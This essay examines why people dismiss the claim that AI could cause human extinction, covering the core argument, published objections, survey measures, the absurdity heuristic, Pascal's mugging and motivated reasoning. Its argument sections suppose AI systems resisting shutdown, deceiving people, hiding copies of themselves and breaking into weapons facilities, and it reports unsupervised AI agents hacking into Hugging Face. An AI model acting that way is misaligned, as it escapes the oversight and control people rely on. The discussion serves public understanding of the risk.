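# Why people first dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI, and what changes their minds

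## The extinction claim, and what it means to dismiss it

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans or permanently takes away humanity's control of its future. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about it for decades, mostly among themselves. Since 2023, heads of AI companies and governments have discussed it in public, and pollsters and social scientists have begun to study how other people react to it. According to a familiar account, most people dismiss the idea when they first hear it, and some change their minds after reading or hearing more. Whether this account is right depends on what the extinction claim is and on what counts as dismissing it or changing one's mind.

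### The argument in brief

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. Nobody knows how to write down exactly what such a system should aim for, so its goals may differ from what its makers intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist people who try to switch it off or change it. If it is also far better than people at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, they may be unable to correct it, and humanity may die out as a result of what it does.

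Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out roughly these steps before they turn to the critics. They compare the problem with goals to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat. They also include the step that an AI system able to improve itself might pass human ability very quickly, an idea they trace to I. J. Good in 1965, though the short version doesn't need it. They treat misuse, such as using AI to make a new pathogen, as a separate route to extinction. None of this requires a conscious machine, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that it does as a common misconception.

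In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP explainer published by Prothom Alo in September 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that AI could wipe out humanity through new pathogens or by talking people into a nuclear war. He added that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably couldn't give all the right answers. The comparison explains why the extinction claim is short on detail, but it also leaves a doubtful listener with very little to check.

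A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not be literal extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who argues from the collapse of civilisation to extinction needs a further mechanism that reaches the survivors. Surveys often ask about something wider. One question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, covers extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term loss of control for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It notes that some experts find such cases implausible and others find them likely enough to deserve attention. A person may therefore dismiss literal extinction but think a permanent loss of control quite possible,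 and whether they look like a sceptic depends on how the question is worded.

### The 2023 statement

A frequently repeated wording of the claim comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The CAIS *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. In the statement's preamble, CAIS explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement should make it easier.

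Survey researchers adopted the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience responded to it at a Harvard book talk, where Soares was speaking about a book he had co-written. The paper mentions two earlier uses, in a 2023 poll of American voters and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The shared wording makes results easier to compare, but the sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can agree with it wholeheartedly, while someone who puts it at 60% and thinks nothing can be done may well disagree.

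### Three ways of not going along

Three people could tick "disagree" beside the CAIS sentence for different reasons, and a poll that records only their answers would not show the difference. The first thinks the sentence sounds like a film plot and moves on to the next question. This is quick dismissal, which means rejecting a claim because of how it sounds or who makes it, before examining the argument. Psychologists would suspect the absurdity heuristic, the mental shortcut of treating a claim as false because it sounds absurd. The second has gone through the argument and found a step that fails, which is an example of considered rejection. The third accepts that the risk exists but would rather governments spent their effort on climate change.

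Published remarks are often no easier to sort. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public arena handles risk, quotes a Washington Post piece in which critics said that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The remark describes only how the claims sound, and without the critics' reasons, readers can't tell whether they had read a great deal on the subject or nothing.

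People who reject the extinction claim after considering it can give reasons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which has six steps, all set before 2070: (1) powerful AI agents become possible and affordable; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with the intended goals are much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals seek power over humans; (5) this grows into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that is an existential catastrophe. Thorstad does not deny that power would be useful for most goals. He observes that money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to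 work, agents must be likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the usual informal reasoning nor the best-known mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish this.

Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand moral instructions well. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, and it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act when carrying out a task. A month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI systems operating without human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, an episode that Prothom Alo also mentions. The break-in still falls far short of an attempt to take permanent control of humanity, which is what Thorstad asks for evidence of.

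Objections of this kind also come from inside the field. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) drew on many conversations with people who work on AI risk to write out their basic case, then listed the gaps she saw in it.

### The objections that Swoboda and colleagues examined

Most critics have made their case in newspapers, interviews and blog posts. In a November 2025 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda and colleagues collected three popular objections from these sources, rewrote each as premises and a conclusion, and tested the premises.

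According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The talk supposedly feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns the attention of companies and legislators towards the future. The paper examines whether each of these effects exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The answers are mostly negative. For instance, ChatGPT better explains the surge of investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that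 this leaves open the effects on funding and regulation, which are the critics' main concern. The objection is about the effects of discussing the risk, so someone could accept it fully and still expect extinction.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only through human carelessness, greed or malice. Since we have reason to curb these anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at virtually everything) takes over. Swoboda and colleagues agree that much of the danger comes through human failings. But if every bad decision anywhere in a machine's history counts as frailty, the premise is true of all technology and we learn nothing about AI from it. To specify which failings matter, a defender of the argument may have to study the takeover scenarios.

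Then there is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, humans would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The paper's reply is that the later checkpoints are weak, because a system with such abilities could earn money, deceive people, break into weapons facilities and hide copies of itself. The early checkpoint, not building the thing, looks better to the paper's seven authors, but it requires people to recognise the danger in time and then to cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. (OpenAI did halt training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, on its own account, so the record is no longer quite blank.)

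Overall, they conclude that the three objections raise real considerations but give no compelling reason to set the risk aside. Two things limit this conclusion. They reconstructed the objections from press statements and don't claim to represent any critic's view exactly, and one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter.

The fullest source for the checkpoints is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of three Canadian academics and a Google vice president. They start from biology. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or the habitat, and they argue that AI does none of these at present. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, and a superintelligence would presumably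 see that and keep them alive. To do without people, it would need an economy automated from the mine to the data centre, and robotics lags far behind software.

The two sides do disagree about whether a superintelligence could overcome its dependence on people. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as vastly capable and infer that it would find a way. Richards and colleagues doubt that intelligence alone can replace mines, ships and power stations. Their objection is stronger against a sudden takeover than against a slow one, in which people automate the economy themselves because it is profitable and pass each checkpoint without noticing.

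The essay concedes that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" and that some research on it is worthwhile. But it argues that, because laws, funds and attention are finite, the risk does not belong with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It compares the risk to that of a large asteroid, which everyone agrees could end humanity and which governments spend relatively little on stopping. Anyone who holds this view would have to tick "disagree" on the CAIS statement, alongside people who gave it no thought.

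### Four measures of taking the risk seriously

Researchers have measured concern in at least four ways, and a change in one need not show up in the others.

Stated probability, nicknamed P(doom) in AI circles, is the chance a person gives to extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put his above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The time limit matters because a 10% chance within a decade is much more alarming than a 10% chance at any time. The assumed conditions matter too. Kestin and Soares, for example, told their respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. Some experts distrust all such figures, including Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, who called them "absolutely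 unscientific" in the AFP explainer.

The CAIS sentence measures agreement that the risk is a priority. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind, or how high it ranks, when nobody has prompted the person. An interviewer can measure it by asking what the country's most important problems are without offering a list. Action is what people do, such as signing, donating, voting or changing jobs. Hoes and Gilardi recorded support for a petition on responsible AI and petition signing as separate outcomes, which makes sense because people support many petitions they never sign.

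Suppose an interviewer asks a woman named Dana what the country's biggest problems are. She names rents, hospital queues and schools, and AI doesn't occur to her. The interviewer then asks how likely it is that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it this century, and she says 10%. She also strongly agrees with the CAIS sentence. Yet over the past year she has written to nobody about it, donated nothing and voted as she always does. Her estimate and her agreement suggest that she is gravely worried, but her list of problems and her behaviour suggest that she hardly cares. A talk might raise her estimate from 10% to 20% without changing how she lives.

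Conversely, someone who gives the risk 1% may devote a career to it, reasoning that 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million. Richards and colleagues object to the extreme form of this reasoning, which they liken to Pascal's wager. It treats extinction as infinitely bad, so any probability above zero makes it outweigh every other problem. If the harm is finite, multiplying it by the probability is reasonable enough, but the conclusion then depends on the 1%, which nobody knows how to measure.

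### Detecting a change of mind

The simplest way to measure whether people change their minds is a pre/post design, in which researchers ask the same people the same question before and after they encounter an argument. Kestin and Soares did this at Harvard and could match the two answers of 89 people. The weakness is that any difference could also have been caused by something else that happened in between, including having already answered the question once.

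A control group helps researchers measure an argument's effect. Its members get irrelevant material or none, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who received the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), some experts read warnings about advanced technology, while a comparison group read a WIRED article about AI that doesn't discuss existential risk.

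A demand effect occurs when people change their answers because they guess what the researcher or speaker wants. People who have just heard a talk on the danger of AI know which answer would please the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. A control group may not remove it either, because only the people who read the warning can guess its purpose.

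Selection effects arise when the people in a study differ from the people the conclusion is about. The Harvard talk was based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and anyone who thought the title ridiculous could skip the talk. Of the roughly 180 people who came, only about half answered both surveys. This is the most troublesome of the four for studying dismissal, because people who dismiss a subject tend not to attend lectures on it.

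We can't assume that most people dismiss the extinction claim at first. In the 2023 poll of American voters that used the CAIS wording, 70% agreed with it. The poll doesn't rule out early dismissal, because agreeing with a sentence takes little effort, and some of those voters may have laughed at the idea when they first heard it. To test this properly, researchers would need to find people who have never heard the argument, record their first response and their reasons, and question them again months later. They would also have to choose their measure beforehand, or they could count Dana on whichever side they liked.

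## Why strange-sounding claims are rejected on sight

People often respond to the extinction claim before anyone has given them an argument for it. At a White House press conference in spring 2023, someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter. David Krueger, an AI researcher who thinks the worry is sane, recounts the scene in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023). We can't know what Jean-Pierre thought of the argument, because the question didn't include one. She may have laughed at the claim itself, or just at hearing it at a press conference.

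There is little direct evidence on such reactions. When Eliezer Yudkowsky reviewed the psychology of large risks in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he knew of no experiments on how people think about human extinction in particular. Explanations of quick dismissal therefore rely on experiments about other dangers, and many come from people who are worried themselves and want to know why others aren't.

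### What a listener notices before the argument

Yudkowsky's earlier post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes the absurdity heuristic as the reverse of representativeness, a better-known shortcut by which people judge something likely when it resembles the typical case. The less an event resembles what normally happens, the less likely it seems. His examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. He also suspects that people react more sharply when a plan depends on the absurd thing. If a man says he saw a little blue man in the street, we shrug, but if he is about to jump off a cliff because he expects a little blue man to catch him, we object at once. People who warn of extinction usually propose a plan too, such as halting a profitable industry.

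The claim that AI could cause human extinction reminds many people of a film. When academics at Cambridge announced in 2012 that they would study threats to human survival, newspapers printed pictures of red-eyed robots and wrote of a "Terminator centre", although AI was only one of the threats. Yudkowsky suggests that a phrase like "end of the world" moves listeners into a "separate magisterium" of myths, novels and movies, where a forecast requires no expertise and a happy or sad ending is a matter of taste. He writes that people who would be horrified to learn that their child had cancer discuss human extinction with perfect calm, though he admits that this observation is only anecdotal. His stronger argument is that a critic may call a novel about an asteroid strike overwrought, but somebody has to study astronomy to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth. By the same reasoning, the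 Terminator films are not evidence for or against the risk from AI.

The claim also lacks a precedent. People who live on flood plains often refuse flood insurance, even at heavily subsidised prices. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that they treat the worst flood they have recently experienced as the worst that can happen. Dams can make this worse, because they stop small floods and people then take fewer precautions against large ones. With human extinction, people have no past experience to judge by. The closest event may be the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which perhaps left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing existed.

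People remember a long line of prophets who wrongly predicted the end of the world. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, concedes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that newcomers will take the AI warning for another doomsday prediction, and asks its supporters not to be too hard on them.

A listener may then turn from the claim to the person making it. PauseAI describes two popular explanations for such claims, that the speakers belong to a cult and that they are helping AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. Both fit what the listener can see, since people who warn about AI are often fervent and fond of jargon, and quite a few work for AI companies. Krueger admits in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (x-risk is short for existential risk) that people who give these warnings can look like flat-earthers at first glance.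 PauseAI thinks people choose these explanations because they are comforting, which would be motivated reasoning. But a listener with no wish either way could also choose them because cults and advertising are more familiar than superintelligence.

Publicly admitting that you believe the claim can also hurt your career or reputation. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, quoted by PauseAI, said that "it was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". One reader of Krueger's list said that people can say only so many weird things before others stop taking them seriously, and that people of low status can say very few.

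Even someone with no career at stake looks to others to see whether a danger is real. Yudkowsky retells an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone in the room, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting people sat there together, somebody reported the smoke only 38% of the time. When one unsuspecting person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Each person looks around for signs of alarm while trying to look calm, and so sees only calm faces. Yudkowsky thinks people who ask why nobody is doing anything about extinction may be in the same position. The comparison is loose, because people had minutes to react to the smoke but have had years to think about AI. Seeing others alarmed can also make a danger seem real, and since the 2023 CAIS statement, people who look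 around can see that some very prominent people are alarmed.

All these reactions fall under the broader term *silliness heuristic*, which covers four kinds of silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it seems obviously wrong, offends common sense, or has no credible expert supporting it. It is practically silly if its being true would change nothing for the listener. It is socially silly if it is associated with low-status people or the wrong brand, so that anyone who considers it looks foolish. It is politically silly if discussing it seems harmful to the listener's community, or if the idea is unacceptable there. Only epistemic silliness bears directly on whether the claim is true, though practical silliness is a fair reason not to look into it. Listeners experience all of this as a single reaction, "oh, that's just silly", and if they have to justify it afterwards, to a pollster for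 instance, they may give an epistemic reason for what was really a social reaction.

### The case for screening

None of this shows that the people who laugh are wrong. Yudkowsky himself warns that every true idea that makes us uncomfortable will seem to match some psychological error, and that people should find an opponent's factual mistakes before accusing them of bias. There is also a good case that screening claims by how they sound is sensible.

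It begins with time. Krueger's list, which he published in 2019, argues that AI researchers who have never given extinction risk the time of day may "on some level" be right. Anyone who examines an argument has already spent hours on it, so they must decide whether to examine it by cruder means. And by those means, Krueger thinks, the case for AI risk does badly. A commenter who already knew the arguments still found six of his eight heuristics quite compelling:

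- people who predicted doom from technology have usually been wrong
- there is no concrete account of the threat
- nobody can test the claim empirically
- the claim is too extreme
- it has little basis in experience with existing AI systems
- the danger is too far off for useful work now

The last two have become less convincing. Since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it has been harder to argue that existing systems have shown no signs of trouble. The others have weakened less.

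The failed-prophecy argument is that someone who had rejected every prediction of the end of the world without a hearing would have been right every time. As critics usually point out, we would see the same record whether extinction was likely or not, because nobody would be left to see a prediction come true. But the record does show that people readily predict doom when none is coming, so the mere fact that someone is predicting it now tells us very little. People who have heard only the prediction are right to carry on as normal, even though they can't rule out that it is true.

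Warnings about technology have a more mixed record than prophecies of the apocalypse. In the 1920s, doctors warned against putting lead in petrol, and the lead went on to poison children for decades. It is therefore false as a general rule that people who opposed inventions such as trains and cars "have always been wrong", though even PauseAI, which itself opposes a technology, writes this. How much the past counts against warnings about AI depends on whether they are more like the prophecies or the warning about leaded petrol, and the past record can't settle that.

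The most thorough defence of refusing to listen is *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander first posted in January 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had been fooled, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped switching sides only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit.

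Alexander concluded that, in ancient history, he couldn't tell a true argument from a clever false one, so the fact that an argument convinced him was no evidence for its conclusion. He now sides with the professors of archaeology, and won't change his mind even if a brilliant case against them makes complete sense to him. He thinks most people are in this position on most subjects, and that they refuse to be convinced of things that sound weird because otherwise any politician, swindler or smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything.

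It can be reasonable to keep rejecting a strange claim after hearing a good argument for it. Suppose a woman gives such a claim a 1% chance of being true, then hears an argument that she thinks she would be three times as likely to hear if the claim were true than if it were false. Out of 10,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true and 9,900 false. If 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones come with an argument this good, she will hear one for 60 true claims and 1,980 false ones. The chance that this claim is true is therefore 60 out of 2,040, or about 2.9%. She has nearly tripled her estimate, but she still thinks the claim is about 97% likely to be false.

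In Alexander's case, false claims come with such arguments as often as true ones. If 60% of each do, she meets the argument 60 times for a true claim and 5,940 times for a false one, so her estimate stays at 1% and she loses nothing by ignoring the argument. Three independent arguments, each of the original strength, would raise her estimate from 1% to about 21%. But three essays by friends who have read the same books may not be independent, and may amount to one argument.

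So the defence depends on how well the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones in the relevant field. Alexander therefore uses it only against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. A machine-learning researcher can't easily justify using it against an argument about machine learning.

His fallback of deferring to experts also works less well for AI than for archaeology. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but computer scientists disagree about extinction, and Hinton and Bengio signed the CAIS statement. A person who can't judge the arguments and defers to the experts will end up uncertain rather than dismissive. Even if the experts all rejected the claim, their agreement would provide no more evidence than one expert's opinion if they had all rejected it because of how it sounded.

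Alexander thinks distrusting arguments has a drawback. People who never learned to do it are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade everyone else to consider it. He is glad that both they and the people who distrust arguments exist.

### When the stakes are enormous

The point about limited time can be stated as a rule: a claim is worth checking only if the chance that it is sound, multiplied by the value of knowing, is greater than the value of the time the check takes. Suppose a proper check takes Omar three hours and he values an hour at £20, so the check takes £60 of his time. A leaflet describes a way to save £500 on heating, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that it's sound. Five per cent of £500 is only £25, so he throws the leaflet away. A neighbour then tells him that a crack in his roof will cost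 him £10,000 if he leaves it. He thinks there is a 5% chance that this is sound too, but 5% of £10,000 is £500, so he goes to look at the roof.

Now a stranger tells Omar about a hidden danger that will kill all eight billion people on Earth. Omar gives the stranger a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, which makes the expected death toll eight. Most people would willingly spend three hours to save eight lives, so by his rule he has to investigate this claim and every similar one. A thousand of them would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The rule was supposed to screen claims, but he can hardly use it to reject any of them, because a speaker can always add more victims.

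Part of the trouble is the arithmetic. Eight billion lives is the value of preventing the disaster, and knowing about it is worth that much only if Omar can then prevent it. Suppose the danger has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and his knowing about it would make the difference one time in a billion. The three hours are then worth about eight billionths of a life, so he can go back to his roof. If he thought the danger 1% likely, they would be worth 0.08 of a life, which easily justifies an afternoon. The corrected rule can therefore tell a 1% danger from a one-in-a-billion danger. But it fails again if the stranger counts future generations. With a hundred billion billion future people at stake, even the one-in-a-billion danger comes to 100 lives. Yudkowsky observes that doubling the stakes doubles the value of information about them. This is mathematically sound, but it lets the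 stranger justify the three hours by claiming large enough stakes.

Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in return for more money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, until he is promising to use magic to give Pascal another 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal grants even a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, the expected gain is 100 happy days, and he gives up the wallet. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the objection to Pascal's original wager, that it relies on an infinite reward, doesn't apply.

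Philosophers have proposed several reasons for Pascal to refuse the mugger. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) takes up a remark by Pascal in Bostrom's version of the story, where he sees perhaps one chance in a thousand of getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If the probability Pascal assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any story in which one person can decide the fate of a vast number of others. According to the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could rule out a story that was probable enough to act on. Another answer is that Pascal might, with equally tiny probability, win an equally vast reward by keeping the wallet, so the two chances cancel.

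These answers work best against a man who promises magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger wants a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it, so Pascal's descendant can't dismiss his argument as a con man's promises.

Some people regard the case for working on AI risk as a mugging of this sort. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* includes the reply that it is more like voting, since one vote almost never decides an election, yet we don't say that voters have been mugged. In an election, the only small probability is the chance that one vote matters, because nobody doubts that the election is real. The comparison therefore holds for people who already think the danger fairly likely and doubt only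 their own influence. Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within a decade, may be badly wrong, but he isn't relying on a tiny probability. Someone who puts it at one in a billion, and is told to work on it anyway because the stakes are so high, has good reason to call that a mugging.

People have to choose between 10% and one in a billion before they have examined anything, but they can make this easier by checking in stages. In ten minutes, they can find out whether well-informed people who disagree with each other mostly give figures in whole percentages or in billionths, which helps them decide whether to use the next three hours to look further. For AI, the figures are mostly percentages, although, as Abbass complained, nobody knows how to measure them.

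### How well "absurd" tracks "false"

Rejecting claims because they sound absurd saves time only if such claims are usually false. Yudkowsky agrees that they usually are. *Absurdity heuristic*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the shortcut a form of "epistemic hygiene". Yudkowsky thinks the shortcut fails when we know a law that ought to override appearances, as when we can calculate that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. He thinks it also fails when we ignore statistics because they sound wrong, and when we think about the distant future, which has often looked absurd to people living fifty years earlier.

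In 1913, prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that he would soon transmit human voices across the Atlantic. Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. The promise had sounded absurd to his accusers because it was unfamiliar. What is familiar also depends on a person's surroundings. Alexander points out that in some circles, "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird.

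Warnings of disaster can also sound absurd and be true. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard was warning colleagues that a chain reaction in uranium might make nuclear weapons possible. Enrico Fermi replied, "Nuts!" As Szilard later told it, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, and Fermi said about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Within six years, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable at the time, but he was wrong to treat 10% as too low to bother with.

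In 2011 the Californian radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May. Newspapers and comedians mocked him, and the day passed without incident. A listener could not have told whether to take Szilard or Camping seriously just from how their claims sounded. Briefly checking their reasons would have helped, because Szilard had a mechanism that other physicists could test in a laboratory, while Camping had calculations based on dates in the Bible. People disagree partly about where the AI warning falls between these two. It comes with a mechanism, but researchers can so far test only parts of it.

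Yudkowsky goes further and claims that, over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". One reader objected that he was thinking only of the absurd-sounding predictions that came true. Another quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

Treating absurdity as evidence against a claim can make a person's predictions more accurate, provided they don't treat it as proof. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one of ten absurd-sounding predictions comes true. Each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities she gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. A sceptic who gives every prediction 1% scores about 0.009, well above the 0.001 or so for someone who says "I don't know" and gives each 50%. But a sceptic who gives each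 one chance in 10,000 scores only about 0.0001, a tenth of the score for admitting ignorance. A forecaster who gives each 10% scores best, at about 0.04.

Everyone has to reject some claims because they sound absurd. In a later post, *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander defends having made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but he would still have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. Even if he had checked that, he would have been assuming that they had no secret construction technology. Every argument eventually rests on a premise that people accept because doubting it seems absurd. Alexander, who counts AI risk among his own beliefs that others find absurd, offers only parts of "a mediocre answer" about when to stop checking. People can keep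 a record of their predictions, and if things they gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are stopping too early.

He also advises people to ask why they have heard of a claim. He heard of Neom because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and he could explain that by a megalomaniac king whom people were afraid to contradict. Many people now hear the extinction claim because scientists such as Hinton and Bengio have signed their names to it. Someone who dismisses it has to explain the signatures, and "they want attention" or "they are selling something" takes much less time to check than the argument.

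## The search for reasons not to believe

A listener may settle for "they are selling something" because it saves her time, or because it spares her from believing that everyone she knows could die. Psychologists would call the second case motivated reasoning, in which wanting a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks and judges evidence. People who worry about AI and people who don't often accuse each other of it. The research both sides rely on is mostly about medical tests, personality and gun laws.

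### How a wish can influence a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the account that most later research starts from. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Even with a directional goal, she can't believe whatever she likes. She tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and she accepts the conclusion only if she succeeds. For example, a student who wants to think she will do well at university searches her memory and finds more successes than failures. She may also come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have led her to remember different things. But if her record is bad enough, she can't build the case and has to accept the bad news.

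How much this limit restrains people depends on the evidence. Someone who failed an exam can't persuade herself that she passed. But human extinction has no precedent, and eminent scientists disagree about the risk from AI, so a person can build a credible case for accepting or rejecting the claim. If Kunda is right, wishes could therefore have a large influence on what people conclude. That influence is hard to detect, because people with no wish either way would also disagree when the evidence is this unsettled.

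*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, by Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, explains that people who like a claim ask "Can I believe this?", while people who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?" The answer to the first question is usually yes, because almost every claim has something in its favour, and the answer to the second is usually no, because almost all evidence has some flaw. Carlsmith's argument for extinction risk has six steps, and nobody has proved any of them. A reader who asks whether she can believe the argument needs only to see that each step is possible. If she asks whether she must believe it, she needs only one doubtful step to reject it, and she will find one.

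What people want to be true can also affect when they stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. Participants were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news stared at it much longer before accepting the result.

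In the second experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student, most of it very unfavorable. They turned over one card at a time and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, looking for something favorable.

These results don't quite fit quick dismissal. Ditto and Lopez's subjects spent longer on the bad news, whereas someone who laughs at the extinction claim spends almost no time on it. Perhaps she is like the subjects with the reassuring strip, in that she already believes life will carry on, likes that conclusion, and sees no reason to keep looking. She may start searching for a way out only when somebody makes the danger seem real. If so, motivated reasoning should lead people to dismiss the claim very quickly at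 first and criticize it unusually thoroughly later. The absurdity heuristic would explain only the quick dismissal, so the thoroughness of people's later objections might help researchers tell the two explanations apart.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on how people respond to arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. Students argued against the ones they disagreed with and accepted the ones they agreed with without challenge. When they could choose whose arguments to read, those who knew most about politics picked like-minded sources 70–75% of the time. But these students already had opinions on gun control. Someone who hears about extinction from AI for the first time may have no opinion to defend, so any motive for rejecting the idea must have another source.

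Motivated scrutiny can also be sound. Dawson and colleagues used a well-known puzzle in which people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must pick the cards that could disprove the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right cards are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. About 20% of people usually get this right. Many overlook the 7 and pick the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

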